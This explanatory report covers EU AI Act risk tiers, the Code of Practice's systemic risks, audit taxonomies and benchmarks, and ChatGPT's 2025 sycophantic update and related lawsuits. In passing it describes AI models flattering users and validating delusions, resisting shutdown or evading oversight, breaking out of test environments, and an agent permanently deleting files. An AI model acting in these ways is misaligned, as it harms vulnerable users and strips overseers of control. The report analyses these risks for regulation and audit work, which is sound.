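The European Commission's *AI Act* page describes four levels of risk for systems:

| Level | What the Act does | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | Bans the practice | Social scoring; emotion recognition at work or in schools |
| High | Allows it under strict duties | Software that sorts CVs; credit scoring; exam scoring |
| Limited | Requires openness about the use of AI | Chatbots; deepfakes |
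| Minimal or none | Adds no specific duties | Spam filters |

A system's risk level depends mostly on whether its use appears on a list, rather than on a measurement of its risk. A CV sorter is high-risk however carefully it is built. The provider of a listed system can argue that it poses no significant risk, but must document that assessment before selling the system.

A provider can also have duties from two levels for the same system. A chatbot that interviews job applicants is high-risk, and its provider must also make sure applicants know they are talking to a machine. For the bank's chatbot, that disclosure would be the main duty. The Act has no rule requiring the chatbot to quote the right fee, which is a matter for consumer law.

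### Sorting models by capability and reach

A general-purpose model has no single use, so its provider can't look it up on a list of uses. The Act instead gives all providers of such models some basic duties, such as documenting the model and respecting copyright, and adds stricter ones for models with "systemic risk". A risk is systemic in the Act's sense if it meets three conditions:

- It is specific to high-impact capabilities, which are those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models.
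- It has a significant impact on the EU market, because of the model's reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.
- It can spread at scale through the companies that build on the model and use it.

The *International AI Safety Report* uses the phrase more broadly, for risks from widespread deployment, which could come from quite weak models.

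Because capability is hard to measure, the Act also presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). A common rule of thumb is six operations per parameter (an adjustable number in the model) for each token of training text. A model with 100 billion parameters and 17 trillion training tokens would need about 6 × 10¹¹ × 1.7 × 10¹³ ≈ 1.02 × 10²⁵ operations, just over the threshold.

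The threshold stays fixed while the most advanced models keep advancing. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, which reproduces part of the EU's code of practice for these models, includes a statement by the independent experts who led the drafting. They assumed that only 5 to 15 providers would have the stricter duties, but they cite estimates that hundreds of models could pass the threshold within a few years. Many of those models would no longer be among the most advanced, so the presumption would cover models that the definition is meant to exclude. The experts suggest raising the threshold, adding measures of capability, or giving providers a quick way to contest the presumption.

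### Which duties apply in December 2026

In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. These are the dates after the amendment:

| Rule | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Eight of the nine bans | 2 February 2025 |
| Ban on AI that makes sexual images of people without consent, or child sexual abuse material | 2 December 2026 |
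| Duties for general-purpose models | 2 August 2025, or 2 August 2027 for models already on the market by then |
| Transparency duties | 2 August 2026 for most |
| Machine-readable marking of AI-generated content by older systems | 2 December 2026 |
| High-risk duties for listed uses, such as hiring | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk duties for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

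The law firm Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* (2026) confirms that the amendment didn't postpone the duties for general-purpose models. The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Jarovsky's *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026) reports that the newest ban carries fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

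Most of the rules for models are therefore in force, while the most demanding rules for systems are a year or more away. The EU postponed them because the technical standards were late and many national authorities weren't ready. The delay weakens, for now, any argument that the model rules can safely leave out a risk because the system rules will deal with it.

### Four risks that every signatory must assess

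The Act requires providers to assess and reduce the systemic risks of their most capable models but gives little detail on how to do so. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets out a method. Its Safety and Security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. Signing the Code is voluntary. OpenAI, Google, Mistral AI and Anthropic voiced support that month, while Meta said it would not sign.

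CSET (2025) described a "presumption of conformity" as a strong reason to sign the Code. Under this presumption, regulators would assume that a company following the Code was complying with the Act. According to the preamble to the 2026 amendment, such codes do not grant this presumption. Providers can still rely on an approved code to show how they meet their duties, but the legal benefit is smaller than CSET suggested.

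Every signatory must assess four risks:

- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear:** the model helps to cause attacks or accidents, for example by making weapons much easier to develop.
- **Loss of control:** people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down the model.
- **Cyber offence:** the model enables large, sophisticated cyberattacks, including on critical infrastructure.
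- **Harmful manipulation:** the model helps someone to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or of people who make high-stakes decisions.

Signatories must also look for other systemic risks. They start by listing possible risks in the five areas of harm from the legal definition, which range from public health to society as a whole. The chapter gives examples, including risks to privacy, non-discrimination, the environment and animal welfare, and risks from concentrated power. Signatories then check each risk against the three legal conditions and consider features that would make it worse, such as how quickly it could happen and whether anyone could reverse it. If a risk is systemic, they write scenarios, test the model, and estimate how likely and how severe the harm would be.

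The four named risks get stricter treatment even after this. For each of them, the signatory must define measurable tiers of capability, including at least one that the model hasn't reached. For other risks, it can choose different criteria if capability tiers aren't suitable. A signatory could also decide that a risk such as discrimination isn't systemic for its model and stop assessing it, but it can't drop a named risk such as cyber offence.

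CSET points out that providers decide for themselves how much risk is acceptable. But they have to set the limits in advance, which makes it harder to move a limit when a finished model exceeds it.

### Capabilities, propensities and affordances

The chapter keeps risks apart from their sources, which it sorts into three groups:

| Source | Meaning | Number listed | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | What a model can do | 14 | Finding security holes; evading human oversight; automating AI research |
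| Propensities | What a model tends to do | 10 | Hallucination; discriminatory bias; resisting changes to its goals |
| Affordances and context | What its surroundings make possible | 13 | Access to tools; number of users; weak human oversight |

Suppose a model can write code that breaks into hospital networks, but refuses to do so and has no internet access. Its capability is dangerous, but its propensity and affordances keep the risk down. Someone could change its propensity by training it further to remove the refusals, and a company could change its affordances by connecting it to the internet. A test of capability alone would miss both changes, because the capability stays the same.

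Separating sources from risks also avoids a problem in the MIT domains, where "governance failure" is listed alongside the harms it can cause. But the three groups of sources don't count equally when a signatory decides whether to release a model. The tiers must refer to capabilities and may also include propensities or estimates of risk. Two equally capable models could be in the same tier even if one has a thousand times as many users, although the signatory should account for the difference when it estimates the risk.

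### From six risks to four

The first draft of the Code, in late 2024, named six systemic risks. Hugging Face's *EU AI Act* (2024), a commentary by the company that runs the model-sharing website, discusses all six, and comparing them with the final text shows what happened to each:

| First draft | Final version |
|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks | Named risk |
| Loss of control | Named risk |
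| Cyber offence | Named risk |
| Large-scale persuasion and manipulation | Named risk, as "harmful manipulation" |
| Automated use of AI in research | A capability that can be a source of risk |
| Large-scale discrimination | Bias is a propensity; non-discrimination is an example to consider |

The drafters revised the text several times in between. The *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), published in March, invited comments on new and unchanged parts before a last round of drafting.

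Hugging Face had objected that automated research is at best a factor in other risks, not a risk or hazard itself, and the final version treats it as such a factor. The change to discrimination went against the company's advice. Hugging Face had considered discrimination and cyber offence better grounded in specific ways of causing harm than the other four, though it doubted that anyone could measure either without knowing how people would use the model.

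Hugging Face also objected more broadly that the list came from a few large developers' own safety policies and concentrated on remote dangers. It expected the main systemic harm to be unintentional and to come from companies using immature AI on an enormous scale. One of its examples is a global outage like the one the security company CrowdStrike caused in 2024, but with AI-written code at fault, which could happen without a malicious user or a model that resists human control. Hugging Face also argued that persuasion depends too much on context to be assessed by testing a model, and that work on speculative risks would take money and staff away from problems with more evidence.

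It proposed three other categories: careless use of AI in critical settings, security problems caused by scale, and abuse that AI makes much cheaper. These categories describe how harm happens. The first would have covered both the outage and an unfair system for awarding unemployment benefits.

Later events have weakened part of this objection. Hugging Face called loss of control speculative and weapons risks remote, but developers have since added safeguards against weapons misuse, and models have broken out of test environments. The point about context remains more convincing. The final chapter partly addresses it by requiring signatories to consider the software around a model and the number of people who use it, but a developer can't know every setting where a model will be used.

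The drafters base their case for a short list on the legal definition. In their chapter, they derive the four risks from the definition's conditions, the sources of risk and international approaches. In their statement, they urge the Commission to apply the stricter duties only to risks specific to the most advanced models. Biased hiring software existed long before large language models, so on this view other parts of the law should deal with discrimination, however much harm it does.

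The disagreement is therefore about the list's purpose. Leaving out discrimination is hard to defend if the list is supposed to cover the largest harms from general-purpose models, but the four risks are a reasonable choice if it covers only the risks that the most advanced models add. The drafters take the second view, which fits the Act better. However, it relies on the rules for high-risk systems to deal with biased hiring, and those rules won't apply until December 2027.

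### Who is responsible inside the company

A company can assess the right risks and still have nobody in charge of them. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a study published in October, examines the part of the Code that deals with this. It concentrates on the measure that requires signatories to assign four responsibilities, because it finds the need for clarification greatest there. The Code suggests who could hold each one:

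| Responsibility | Task | Possible holder |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | Supervise how the company handles systemic risk | A risk committee of the board |
| Ownership | Manage the risks and respond to serious incidents | The head of research or of product |
| Support and monitoring | Help with that work and check it | A chief risk officer |
| Assurance | Tell the board whether the work is adequate | The head of internal audit, with outside help |

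Under this arrangement, the chief risk officer must not also run research or product development. Suppose a new model scores just below a cyber-offence tier a week before its release. The head of product is responsible for the risk but also wants to release the model, so someone with no stake in the release should check the result. Such a check could help counter the kind of pressure that led Uber's engineers to turn off their car's emergency brake, though a chief risk officer may still report to a chief executive who wants the release too.

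The study interprets the measure based on its wording, its purpose and the surrounding law, and compares it with good practice in other safety-critical industries. It turns the results into priorities for companies and a detailed checklist. It also covers, more briefly, the duties to give these people enough staff, money, information and computing power, and to promote a healthy risk culture.

The four responsibilities are divided by job within the company and are the same for every kind of risk. If a risk fits two categories, such as a model that manipulates its own supervisors, the same people are responsible for it under both, so it doesn't go unassigned. But these responsibilities apply only to the model's provider, not to the companies that build on the model.

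### One model, three companies

Suppose a developer releases a model that took 3 × 10²⁵ operations to train. A software company uses it to build a tool that reads CVs and scores applicants out of 100. An employer with 400 applicants for a job uses the tool and interviews the top 20. The tool takes ten points off for any career gap longer than six months, which lowers more women's scores than men's because women take more parental leave.

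| Company | Role under the Act | Main duties | In December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Provider of a model with systemic risk | Document the model; inform companies that build on it; assess systemic risks; report serious incidents | In force for new models |
| Software company | Provider of a high-risk system | Manage risks; check data for bias; design for human oversight; show that the tool complies | From December 2027 |
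| Employer | Deployer of a high-risk system | Follow the instructions; assign competent people to oversee the tool; inform applicants | From December 2027 |

The developer could reasonably decide that lower scores for career gaps aren't a systemic risk, since much simpler software can do the same thing. The software company is best placed to find the fault, but the Act doesn't yet require it to look. Laws on equal treatment and data protection already apply, but to use them, a rejected applicant would have to suspect that the tool was unfair, and most will only know that they didn't get an interview.

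The high-risk duties may not change much for this tool in December 2027 either. If the software company starts selling it before then, the duties will apply only after a significant change to the tool's design, and the company can keep selling new copies of the old design. (Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case.) Companies therefore have a reason to release systems early and change them little. If the software company redesigned the tool to remove the penalty for career gaps, and the change counted as significant, it would lose the exemption.

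### When someone changes the tool

Under the Act, a company that substantially modifies a high-risk system becomes its provider. If the employer retrains the tool on its own past hiring decisions, it could take over the software company's duties for that version. The 2026 amendment then requires the software company to give the employer technical documentation and access for testing, and to explain the tool's known limitations and failure modes. Regulators can fine companies that don't comply.

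The employer might instead save money by pasting CVs into an ordinary office chatbot and asking for scores. Using a general system for this high-risk purpose would also make the employer the provider. The chatbot's seller would have to give the employer the same help, unless the seller had clearly specified that customers must not turn the chatbot into a high-risk system. One sentence in the terms of use could be enough. The employer would then have all of a provider's duties but no right to the information it needs to carry them out.

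This exception is fair to the seller, which didn't offer a hiring tool and warned customers against making one, but it doesn't help the applicants, who never saw the terms. An employer that also hasn't read the terms probably won't realise it has become a provider.

### Where information gets lost

The employer's mistake is easier to make because each company knows only part of what happened. The developer sends its full safety report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. The Code requires the developer to publish a summary only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, so the software company may never learn how the model treats CVs with career gaps. From December 2027, the two companies will need a written agreement on what information and technical access the software company gets. This requirement covers free and open-source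 general-purpose models, but other open-source components are exempt.

More information is lost between the software company and the employer. The tool may have worked well in tests on engineers' CVs, but the employer may use it to hire nurses. Only the employer can compare the tool's scores with the people it eventually hired. If 50 employers each reject a few more women than they should, each may have too few cases to notice, and the software company will see the pattern only if they share their results.

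The Code provides a way to send such information back to the developer. Signatories must tell other companies and users how to report serious incidents, which include breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. After learning that its model was involved in such a breach, a signatory has 15 days to send an initial report to the AI Office. Someone still has to recognise the discrimination and trace it to the model, but the tool's scoring rules are an equally likely cause.

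Supervision is divided the same way. The AI Office supervises the developer's model, and a national authority supervises the software company and the employer. If an applicant complained about a low score, the two regulators might both have to work out whether the model or the tool was at fault. If the developer had built the hiring tool itself, the AI Office would generally supervise both the model and the tool, but the employer would still answer to the national authority.

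### An agent with no fixed purpose

The rules for models cover AI agents fairly well. The Code lists acting autonomously, using tools and colluding with other AI systems among its sources of systemic risk. Signatories must also test a model under conditions that match its expected use, including the tools that companies are likely to connect to it, so they can't test a model only as a chatbot if they expect it to run agents.

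The rules for systems are harder to apply, because they depend on what a system is for. Suppose a manager tells an office agent to find someone to cover for a colleague starting Monday. The agent searches a professional network, ranks 60 people and writes to the top three. Ranking candidates is a high-risk use, but the seller sold the agent as an office assistant and the manager never asked for a ranking, so it is hard to tell whether the high-risk rules apply.

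One could argue that the manager made the employer a provider by giving the agent a hiring task, even though this took no technical work. One could also argue that the seller should have expected an office assistant to receive such requests. The second reading would protect applicants better, because the seller can test or block the agent's rankings and most employers can't. Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus* (2026) reports that the Commission published draft guidelines on classifying high-risk systems in 2026. The final version could settle such cases.

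The 2026 amendment does mention agents, in a list of codes that shows which kinds of AI an outside assessor is qualified to check. It puts "agentic AI" under a catch-all code, "other emerging AI technologies not covered by other codes". But most current agents run on general-purpose models, and systems built on those already have their own code. An assessor could therefore place the same agent under either code, or conclude that the catch-all excludes it. An outside assessor wouldn't check the office agent at all, because biometric systems are the only listed uses with codes, and providers of hiring systems check their own compliance.

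## Two taxonomies made for auditors

An assessor who knows which legal category an AI agent belongs to still has to decide what to test. Two frameworks from 2026 are meant to help. Eticas, a company that sells AI audits, built its taxonomy around test methods. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) chose categories of harm that an auditor could link directly to what a developer did or failed to do.

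### One subcategory for each test method

*The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* has 10 categories, such as privacy, reliability and agentic AI, which divide into 21 groups and 70 subcategories. Eticas splits a risk into separate subcategories if assessing it would take two different methods, and merges two risks if auditors would always test them together. It forms the groups in a similar way. Bias, for example, has separate groups for unequal outcomes, which auditors need statistics to find; demeaning portrayals, which require examining content; and bias that grows over time, which requires long-term monitoring. A full audit of one system usually covers between ten and thirty subcategories.

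The rule makes audits easier to plan, but it also ties the taxonomy to auditors' current methods. If someone invented a single test for two subcategories, Eticas would have to merge them, even though the harms would not have changed.

Only eight categories and 32 subcategories are public. Eticas considers the rest "emerging" and keeps them internal until their definitions are stable. One of the unpublished categories covers over-reliance on AI and the loss of meaningful human control, so an outside auditor using the public version as a checklist would find no category for a worker who stops checking an agent's output.

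Eticas also compared its taxonomy with a list of 12 risks of generative AI from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. It found that the taxonomy covered seven of them directly and four partly. The taxonomy has no category for the twelfth, intellectual property, because Eticas says testing a system can't settle copyright questions.

### Risks and mechanisms

Eticas separates each risk from its mechanisms, which are the concrete ways it can happen. When it worked through its main example, a leak of personal data had three mechanisms:

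- **Disclosure:** the model reveals data that someone put into the conversation.
- **Memorisation:** the model repeats data from its training.
- **Cross-customer contamination:** one customer's data reaches another customer.

A model could be safe from one of these risks and fail badly on another. Eticas has tests for disclosure and memorisation but not yet for contamination. The taxonomy still lists contamination, so readers can see that the risk exists and is untested.

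Disclosure and memorisation need different data and test procedures. By the splitting rule, they should arguably be two subcategories, but Eticas keeps them together because the harm is the same. This seems sensible, but it means the rule doesn't fully determine the boundaries between subcategories.

### From a leak to a grade

To show how an audit would work, Eticas used published results for an early version of GPT-4 from DecodingTrust, a public set of tests. The test it used puts email addresses into a conversation and measures how often the model reveals them. In two of the three conditions, the conversation also includes examples of the model revealing an address.

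| Condition | Addresses revealed | Severity, from 0 to 5 |
|---|---|---|
| No examples | 0% | 1 |
| One example | 51% | 4 |
| Three examples | 84% | 5 |

Eticas converts each rate into a severity using fixed bands, and the highest severity determines the grade. Here the highest severity is 5, so the model gets an E, the lowest grade. Eticas also marks the problem as "systemic" because two of the three results have a severity of at least 3.

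The three rates average 45%, but that figure would hide the most useful finding, that the model protects the addresses until someone shows it a single example of a leak. Eticas also calculates a separate rate for each type of personal data. Otherwise, a model that often leaked phone numbers could get a good result by protecting everything else.

Newer research supports looking at the worst result. Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026), in *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence*, tested 18 models with reworded questions, follow-up challenges and simulated tasks. Safety scores, out of 100, were 14 to 37 points lower when they counted the worst result for each question instead of the average. Gemma 4 31B and Llama 3.1 8B both averaged 72, but their worst-case scores were 50 and 36. Some of the drop is probably due to chance, since the lowest of several results will be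 below the average even if the conditions make no real difference.

Grading by the worst result makes the grade depend on how hard the auditor tries. Adding a fourth condition to the email test could make the grade worse but never better. Two auditors could therefore give the same system different grades, and a company that can choose its auditor has a reason to prefer the less thorough one.

The grade also leaves out how often people would try such a thing. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) shows how much this can matter. Claude 3 Haiku, an older model, refused 98% of test requests involving self-harm and 95% of those involving hate or toxic content. After accounting for how common each kind of request is in real conversations, Yu and colleagues estimated about 10 unsafe answers per million queries for self-harm and 70 for hate.

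### Where the severity bands come from

The bands are stricter for memorisation, where severity 5 starts at a rate of 30%, than for disclosure, where it starts at 60%. Eticas argues that a user who types in personal data has some idea that the model could repeat it, whereas nobody in the conversation expects the model to reproduce data from its training.

This is a good reason to have a lower threshold for memorisation, but it doesn't explain why the thresholds are 30% and 60%. If severity 5 for disclosure started at 85%, the worst result in the example would only be severity 4. Eticas calls the bands a first attempt that it will refine, and says that in regulated settings a single leak may deserve a higher severity whatever the rate. Weakly justified scales are common in this field. Of the 210 AI safety benchmarks that Yu and colleagues reviewed, only 36 distinguish levels of severity, and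 14 of those give a principled reason for the levels.

The example illustrates the method but doesn't show how current models perform. It uses an old model and public test data, and it covers one subcategory of privacy. So far, Eticas has run the whole procedure only on selected risks in two categories, privacy and bias. It has a commercial interest in showing that the method works. It also keeps most of its other thresholds private, so outsiders can check the calculation for email addresses but would have to trust Eticas on most other grades.

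### Harms an auditor can trace to a developer

Brundage and colleagues propose audits of companies that develop the most capable general-purpose AI, which they define as systems no more than a year behind the best. They want auditors to check what these companies say about safety and to compare their practices with their own policies, the law and good practice in the industry. Their list has four categories of risk, and they judged how well existing rules cover each one:

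| Category | Example | Company policies | California and New York laws | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intentional misuse | Fraud, cyberattacks | Partly | Partly | Fully |
| Unintended system behaviour | An agent permanently deletes important files | Partly | Partly | Fully |
| Information security | Theft of a model or of customers' data | Fully | Fully | Fully |
| Emergent social phenomena | Emotional dependence on a chatbot | Partly | Not covered | Partly |

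The last category covers harms that arise when people and AI interact but that involve neither misuse nor unintended behaviour. Someone who becomes addicted to a chatbot isn't misusing it, and the chatbot may be doing what its developer intended. With only the first three categories, an auditor could examine such a case and find nothing to report. But the category is defined partly by what it excludes, so it could easily become a catch-all.

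Brundage and colleagues leave out structural risks, such as people losing skills because they rely on AI for analysis, changes to the whole economy, and a society that becomes more vulnerable to power cuts because it uses so much AI. They do this because they want audits to focus on harms directly linked to a company's action or inaction. They don't object to auditing structural risks, and they think requiring companies to disclose more could help people deal with these risks.

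This is a reasonable limit for an audit, which needs a company to question and records to inspect. But it is hard to decide which risks fall within it. The list includes emotional dependence but not loss of skills, although both develop slowly through ordinary use. A developer can design a chatbot to encourage less emotional dependence, or design an assistant to prompt people to check its answers. If researchers showed that such design choices affect people's skills, loss of skills would have the direct link that Brundage and colleagues look for.

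They checked their list against the 300 most recent entries in the AI Incident Database. The list covered all of them except those without very significant harm, such as invented citations in a textbook, and those involving other kinds of AI, such as self-driving cars. This is good evidence that the list covers the serious incidents people report. But incident databases rarely record slow harms, so the check is no evidence that leaving out structural risks is safe.

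### Auditing the whole company

Brundage and colleagues warn auditors against "abstraction errors", where a correct finding about one part of a company leads to a wrong conclusion about the whole. For example, an auditor might find that a developer's public chatbot is safe while its staff use an internal version with much broader permissions. A finding can also go out of date when the company changes the instructions or filters around a model, even if the model itself stays the same.

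They also propose four levels of assurance for how much an auditor has verified. At the lower levels, the auditor relies heavily on information from the company, while at the highest, the auditor can rule out significant deception by it. The first level is current best practice, and the top two aren't yet feasible. The level matters as much as the category, because "no serious misuse risk found" means little if the auditor only read the company's own report. Some of the paper's authors work for AI evaluation organisations such as METR and Apollo Research, so they too have an interest in more auditing.

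The proposal doesn't cover companies that only use other companies' models. The bank whose chatbot quoted an old fee would need a different audit, even if the model's developer had passed at the highest level.

### Evidence about models, systems and governance

Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, consider audits that a company arranges for itself, by auditors who report directly to its board. They compare three levels at which auditors can collect evidence:

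| Level | What auditors check | What the evidence shows | Cost | How quickly it goes out of date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Dangerous capabilities; whether filters block harmful output | What the model can do, more directly than at any other level | High | Quickly |
| System | Access controls, monitoring, response to incidents | Whether safeguards work in real use, but not how dangerous the model is | Medium | More slowly |
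| Governance | Who approves a release; who can stop one | Whether the right people decide, but not whether safeguards work | Low | Slowly |

These ratings are the paper's judgments, not measurements, but its reasons are convincing. Model tests require specialists, who are scarce, and new ways of attacking models soon make the results obsolete. System audits can draw on decades of experience in IT security. Governance audits mostly involve interviews and documents, and the people with authority over releases don't change often.

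Governance audits are cheap and stay current longest, so a company might rely on them too much. Gomez and colleagues give the example of Equifax, an American credit-reporting company that suffered a huge data breach in 2017. Equifax had documented its risks and its procedures for handling incidents, but it hadn't fixed known security holes, and attackers used them. An audit could have correctly confirmed every year that the procedures existed without making anyone's data safer.

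The bank's chatbot shows how the levels could complement one another. An audit of the model would find nothing wrong, but an audit of the system could find the old fee table. An audit of governance could find that nobody was responsible for removing old documents, which would help the bank avoid the same mistake with its mortgage rates.

Combining the levels costs the most in total, but Gomez and colleagues suggest auditing each at a different frequency. Yearly audits suit governance and stable technical controls, while models and fast-changing controls need more frequent checks. They cite an estimate that major new models appear about every 110 days, so a yearly audit would miss roughly two releases out of three. Even a rapid review with a narrower scope takes six to eight weeks, about half the time between releases.

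### How much the benchmarks cover

Benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions, are a common source of evidence about models. Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025), in *Bench-2-CoP*, measured how well six popular ones cover the four risks that the EU's Code of Practice names. They had a language model sort 194,955 questions by the capabilities and tendencies that the Code links to systemic risk. On a sample of 597 questions, its choices agreed well with those of human experts, with a kappa of 0.75 for capabilities and 0.82 for tendencies. The team then decided which capabilities and tendencies contribute to each risk and added up the questions:

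| Risk | Questions | Share of all questions | Largest contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful manipulation | 171,846 | 88.2% | Hallucination |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | 3,396 | 1.7% | Tendency to use capabilities harmfully |
| Cyber offence | 1,595 | 0.8% | Lawlessness |
| Loss of control | 844 | 0.4% | Misalignment with human intent |

None of the questions tested whether a model could evade human oversight, copy or improve itself, or automate AI research.

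The figure for manipulation greatly overstates how many questions test for it. Prandi and colleagues counted hallucination as part of manipulation, and they counted many ordinary factual questions as tests of hallucination because a model could answer them wrongly. Only 642 questions, less than 0.4% of the total for manipulation, tested the ability to manipulate, persuade or deceive. They also counted a question several times if it fitted several parts of a risk.

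The other figures probably understate what developers test. Developers publish their results on most of the six benchmarks, and the count excludes confidential and specialised evaluations. It also excludes SecureBio, a biosecurity test that the team found both OpenAI and Anthropic using. The study therefore gives strong evidence that the best-known public benchmarks barely cover three of the four risks, but weaker evidence that nobody tests for them.

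More tests are available now. Emmerson and colleagues used 1,188 questions from 19 public benchmarks, chosen to cover all four risks. This newer study doesn't show that developers have changed which tests they report, because Emmerson and colleagues looked for tests that fit the risks, whereas Prandi and colleagues started from the tests that developers reported. Its coverage is also uneven. Of the 12,039 answers that both of its AI graders scored, 55% concerned manipulation and 5% concerned loss of control. These figures exclude questions with fixed answers.

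More benchmarks don't necessarily cover more risks. Yu and colleagues found that 81% of the 210 safety benchmarks they reviewed test only for risks that their designers had specified in advance. In 68% of them, the model gives only one reply, which makes it hard to test for risks that develop over time, such as gradual manipulation.

For some categories outside the Code's four risks, the main obstacle is a lack of data. Reuel and colleagues found that only 8% of developers' reports mentioned the working conditions of the people who label training data and moderate content. Outside researchers usually fill such gaps. Their evaluations of social impacts averaged 2.64 for detail on a scale from 0 to 3, compared with 0.77 for developers' own. But outside researchers can't study working conditions properly unless developers disclose who did the work and where.

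### A category without a valid test

A test is valid if it measures what people use it to measure. Suppose an auditor looks for benchmark questions labeled "loss of control". In the set that Prandi and colleagues sorted, 813 of the 844 questions with that label have it because they concern misalignment, and most of those ask about ethical theories from philosophy exams. A model trained on enough philosophy could get 95% of them right. The audit report would show an excellent score for loss of control, even though nobody had checked whether people could shut the model down.

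Each step looks reasonable. Loss of control involves misalignment, misalignment involves values, and exam questions about ethics involve values too. Yu and colleagues call this a chain of proxies, in which each substitute is a little further from the danger people care about. The same thing happened with the ability to process images and sound, which seemed the best-covered capability in the six benchmarks. Most of the questions on it only described a picture or diagram in words.

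Changing a valid test can also make it invalid. Emmerson and colleagues reworded their questions so that models couldn't rely on memorised answers. A human rater compared 96 of the new versions with the originals and judged that 83% still tested the same harm, but for manipulation, only half of the simple rewordings did. The sample was small, with eight pairs for each combination of risk and type of change, but it suggests that some differences in the manipulation scores came from the questions rather than the models.

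Readers of an audit are unlikely to notice such problems. When Emmerson and colleagues showed their results to 21 people online, 20 said they understood what the scores meant, but only 10 said they understood what the scores did not represent.

Auditors can reduce the danger by leaving a category visibly empty when they have no good test for it, as Eticas does with cross-customer leaks. Benchmark designers can state which risks their tests leave out, which only 34% of those in the review by Yu and colleagues do. Auditors can also try a test on models they know to be different. If a model trained to resist shutdown scores as well as one that always complies, the test doesn't measure loss of control.

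When no test of the model is good enough, evidence from the system may still be useful. An auditor could hold an unannounced drill and measure how long the staff take to stop a running agent. This would show whether the staff can stop the agent they have, but not whether a more capable one would resist.

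## Chatbots and users in distress: one harm, several categories

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to ChatGPT within days of releasing it because the chatbot had become far too agreeable, although the update had passed most of the company's checks. Families and state governments have since sued OpenAI over suicides and delusions that they blame on ChatGPT. Most AI risk taxonomies have a category that fits such harm, and several have more than one.

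### The update that OpenAI withdrew

OpenAI released the new version of GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, on 24 and 25 April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered people and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Researchers call this behaviour sycophancy. The problem was clear by Sunday 27 April, and OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

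The automated tests before release had looked good, and users in a small trial had liked the new version. Some of OpenAI's expert testers thought the model felt "slightly off", but none of the release tests measured sycophancy. The safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with malicious users, although OpenAI also checked answers to questions about suicide and health. OpenAI released the update anyway and later called that the wrong decision. This is the company's own account, but it had little reason to invent the admission that it overrode its testers' doubts.

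### What the plaintiffs allege

The best-known lawsuit concerns Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California who died by suicide on 11 April 2025, two weeks before the update. The update therefore can't explain his death. His parents sued OpenAI in August for wrongful death, product liability and negligence. They allege that OpenAI blocks requests for copyrighted material but chose not to block conversations about self-harm, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*.

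OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Raine's death. It told the court that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had described having suicidal thoughts for years before he used it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). OpenAI's *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) adds that the complaint quoted selected parts of his chats. Even if these claims are true, they don't settle the case, because a chatbot could recommend a helpline 100 times and still give a harmful answer later.

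In November 2025, plaintiffs in seven more suits alleged that OpenAI rushed GPT-4o's release and limited its safety testing, according to Axios' *OpenAI faces seven more suits over safety, mental health* (2025). A California court has since coordinated 12 cases. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) lists five deaths among eight of them. Three of the five who died were adults, the oldest aged 48, so protecting children would address only part of the alleged harm. Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm* reports a later suit in which a man with bipolar disorder alleges that ChatGPT deepened his delusions and encouraged him to attempt suicide.

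In June 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI* (Florida Attorney General's Office, 2026) accuses the company of suppressing internal safety warnings. On 14 October, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed eight more suits. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) points out that the states share lawyers and that their complaints contain long identical passages, so these are not eight independent investigations. Texas sued nine days later. *Ken Paxton sues ChatGPT-maker OpenAI* (Klibanoff, 2026) notes that Elon Musk, whose AI business competes with OpenAI, is backing the Texas attorney general's campaign for the US Senate.

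The eight states mainly claim that OpenAI told the public ChatGPT was safe when it wasn't. They allege that ChatGPT has encouraged delusions, given dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage violence and suicide. Arizona also alleges that ChatGPT sometimes discourages teenagers from telling their parents what they have told the chatbot, according to the Associated Press's *Eight U.S. states are suing OpenAI* (2026). The states are suing under consumer protection law, so they may be able to win by showing that OpenAI misled people, without proving that ChatGPT caused a particular death.

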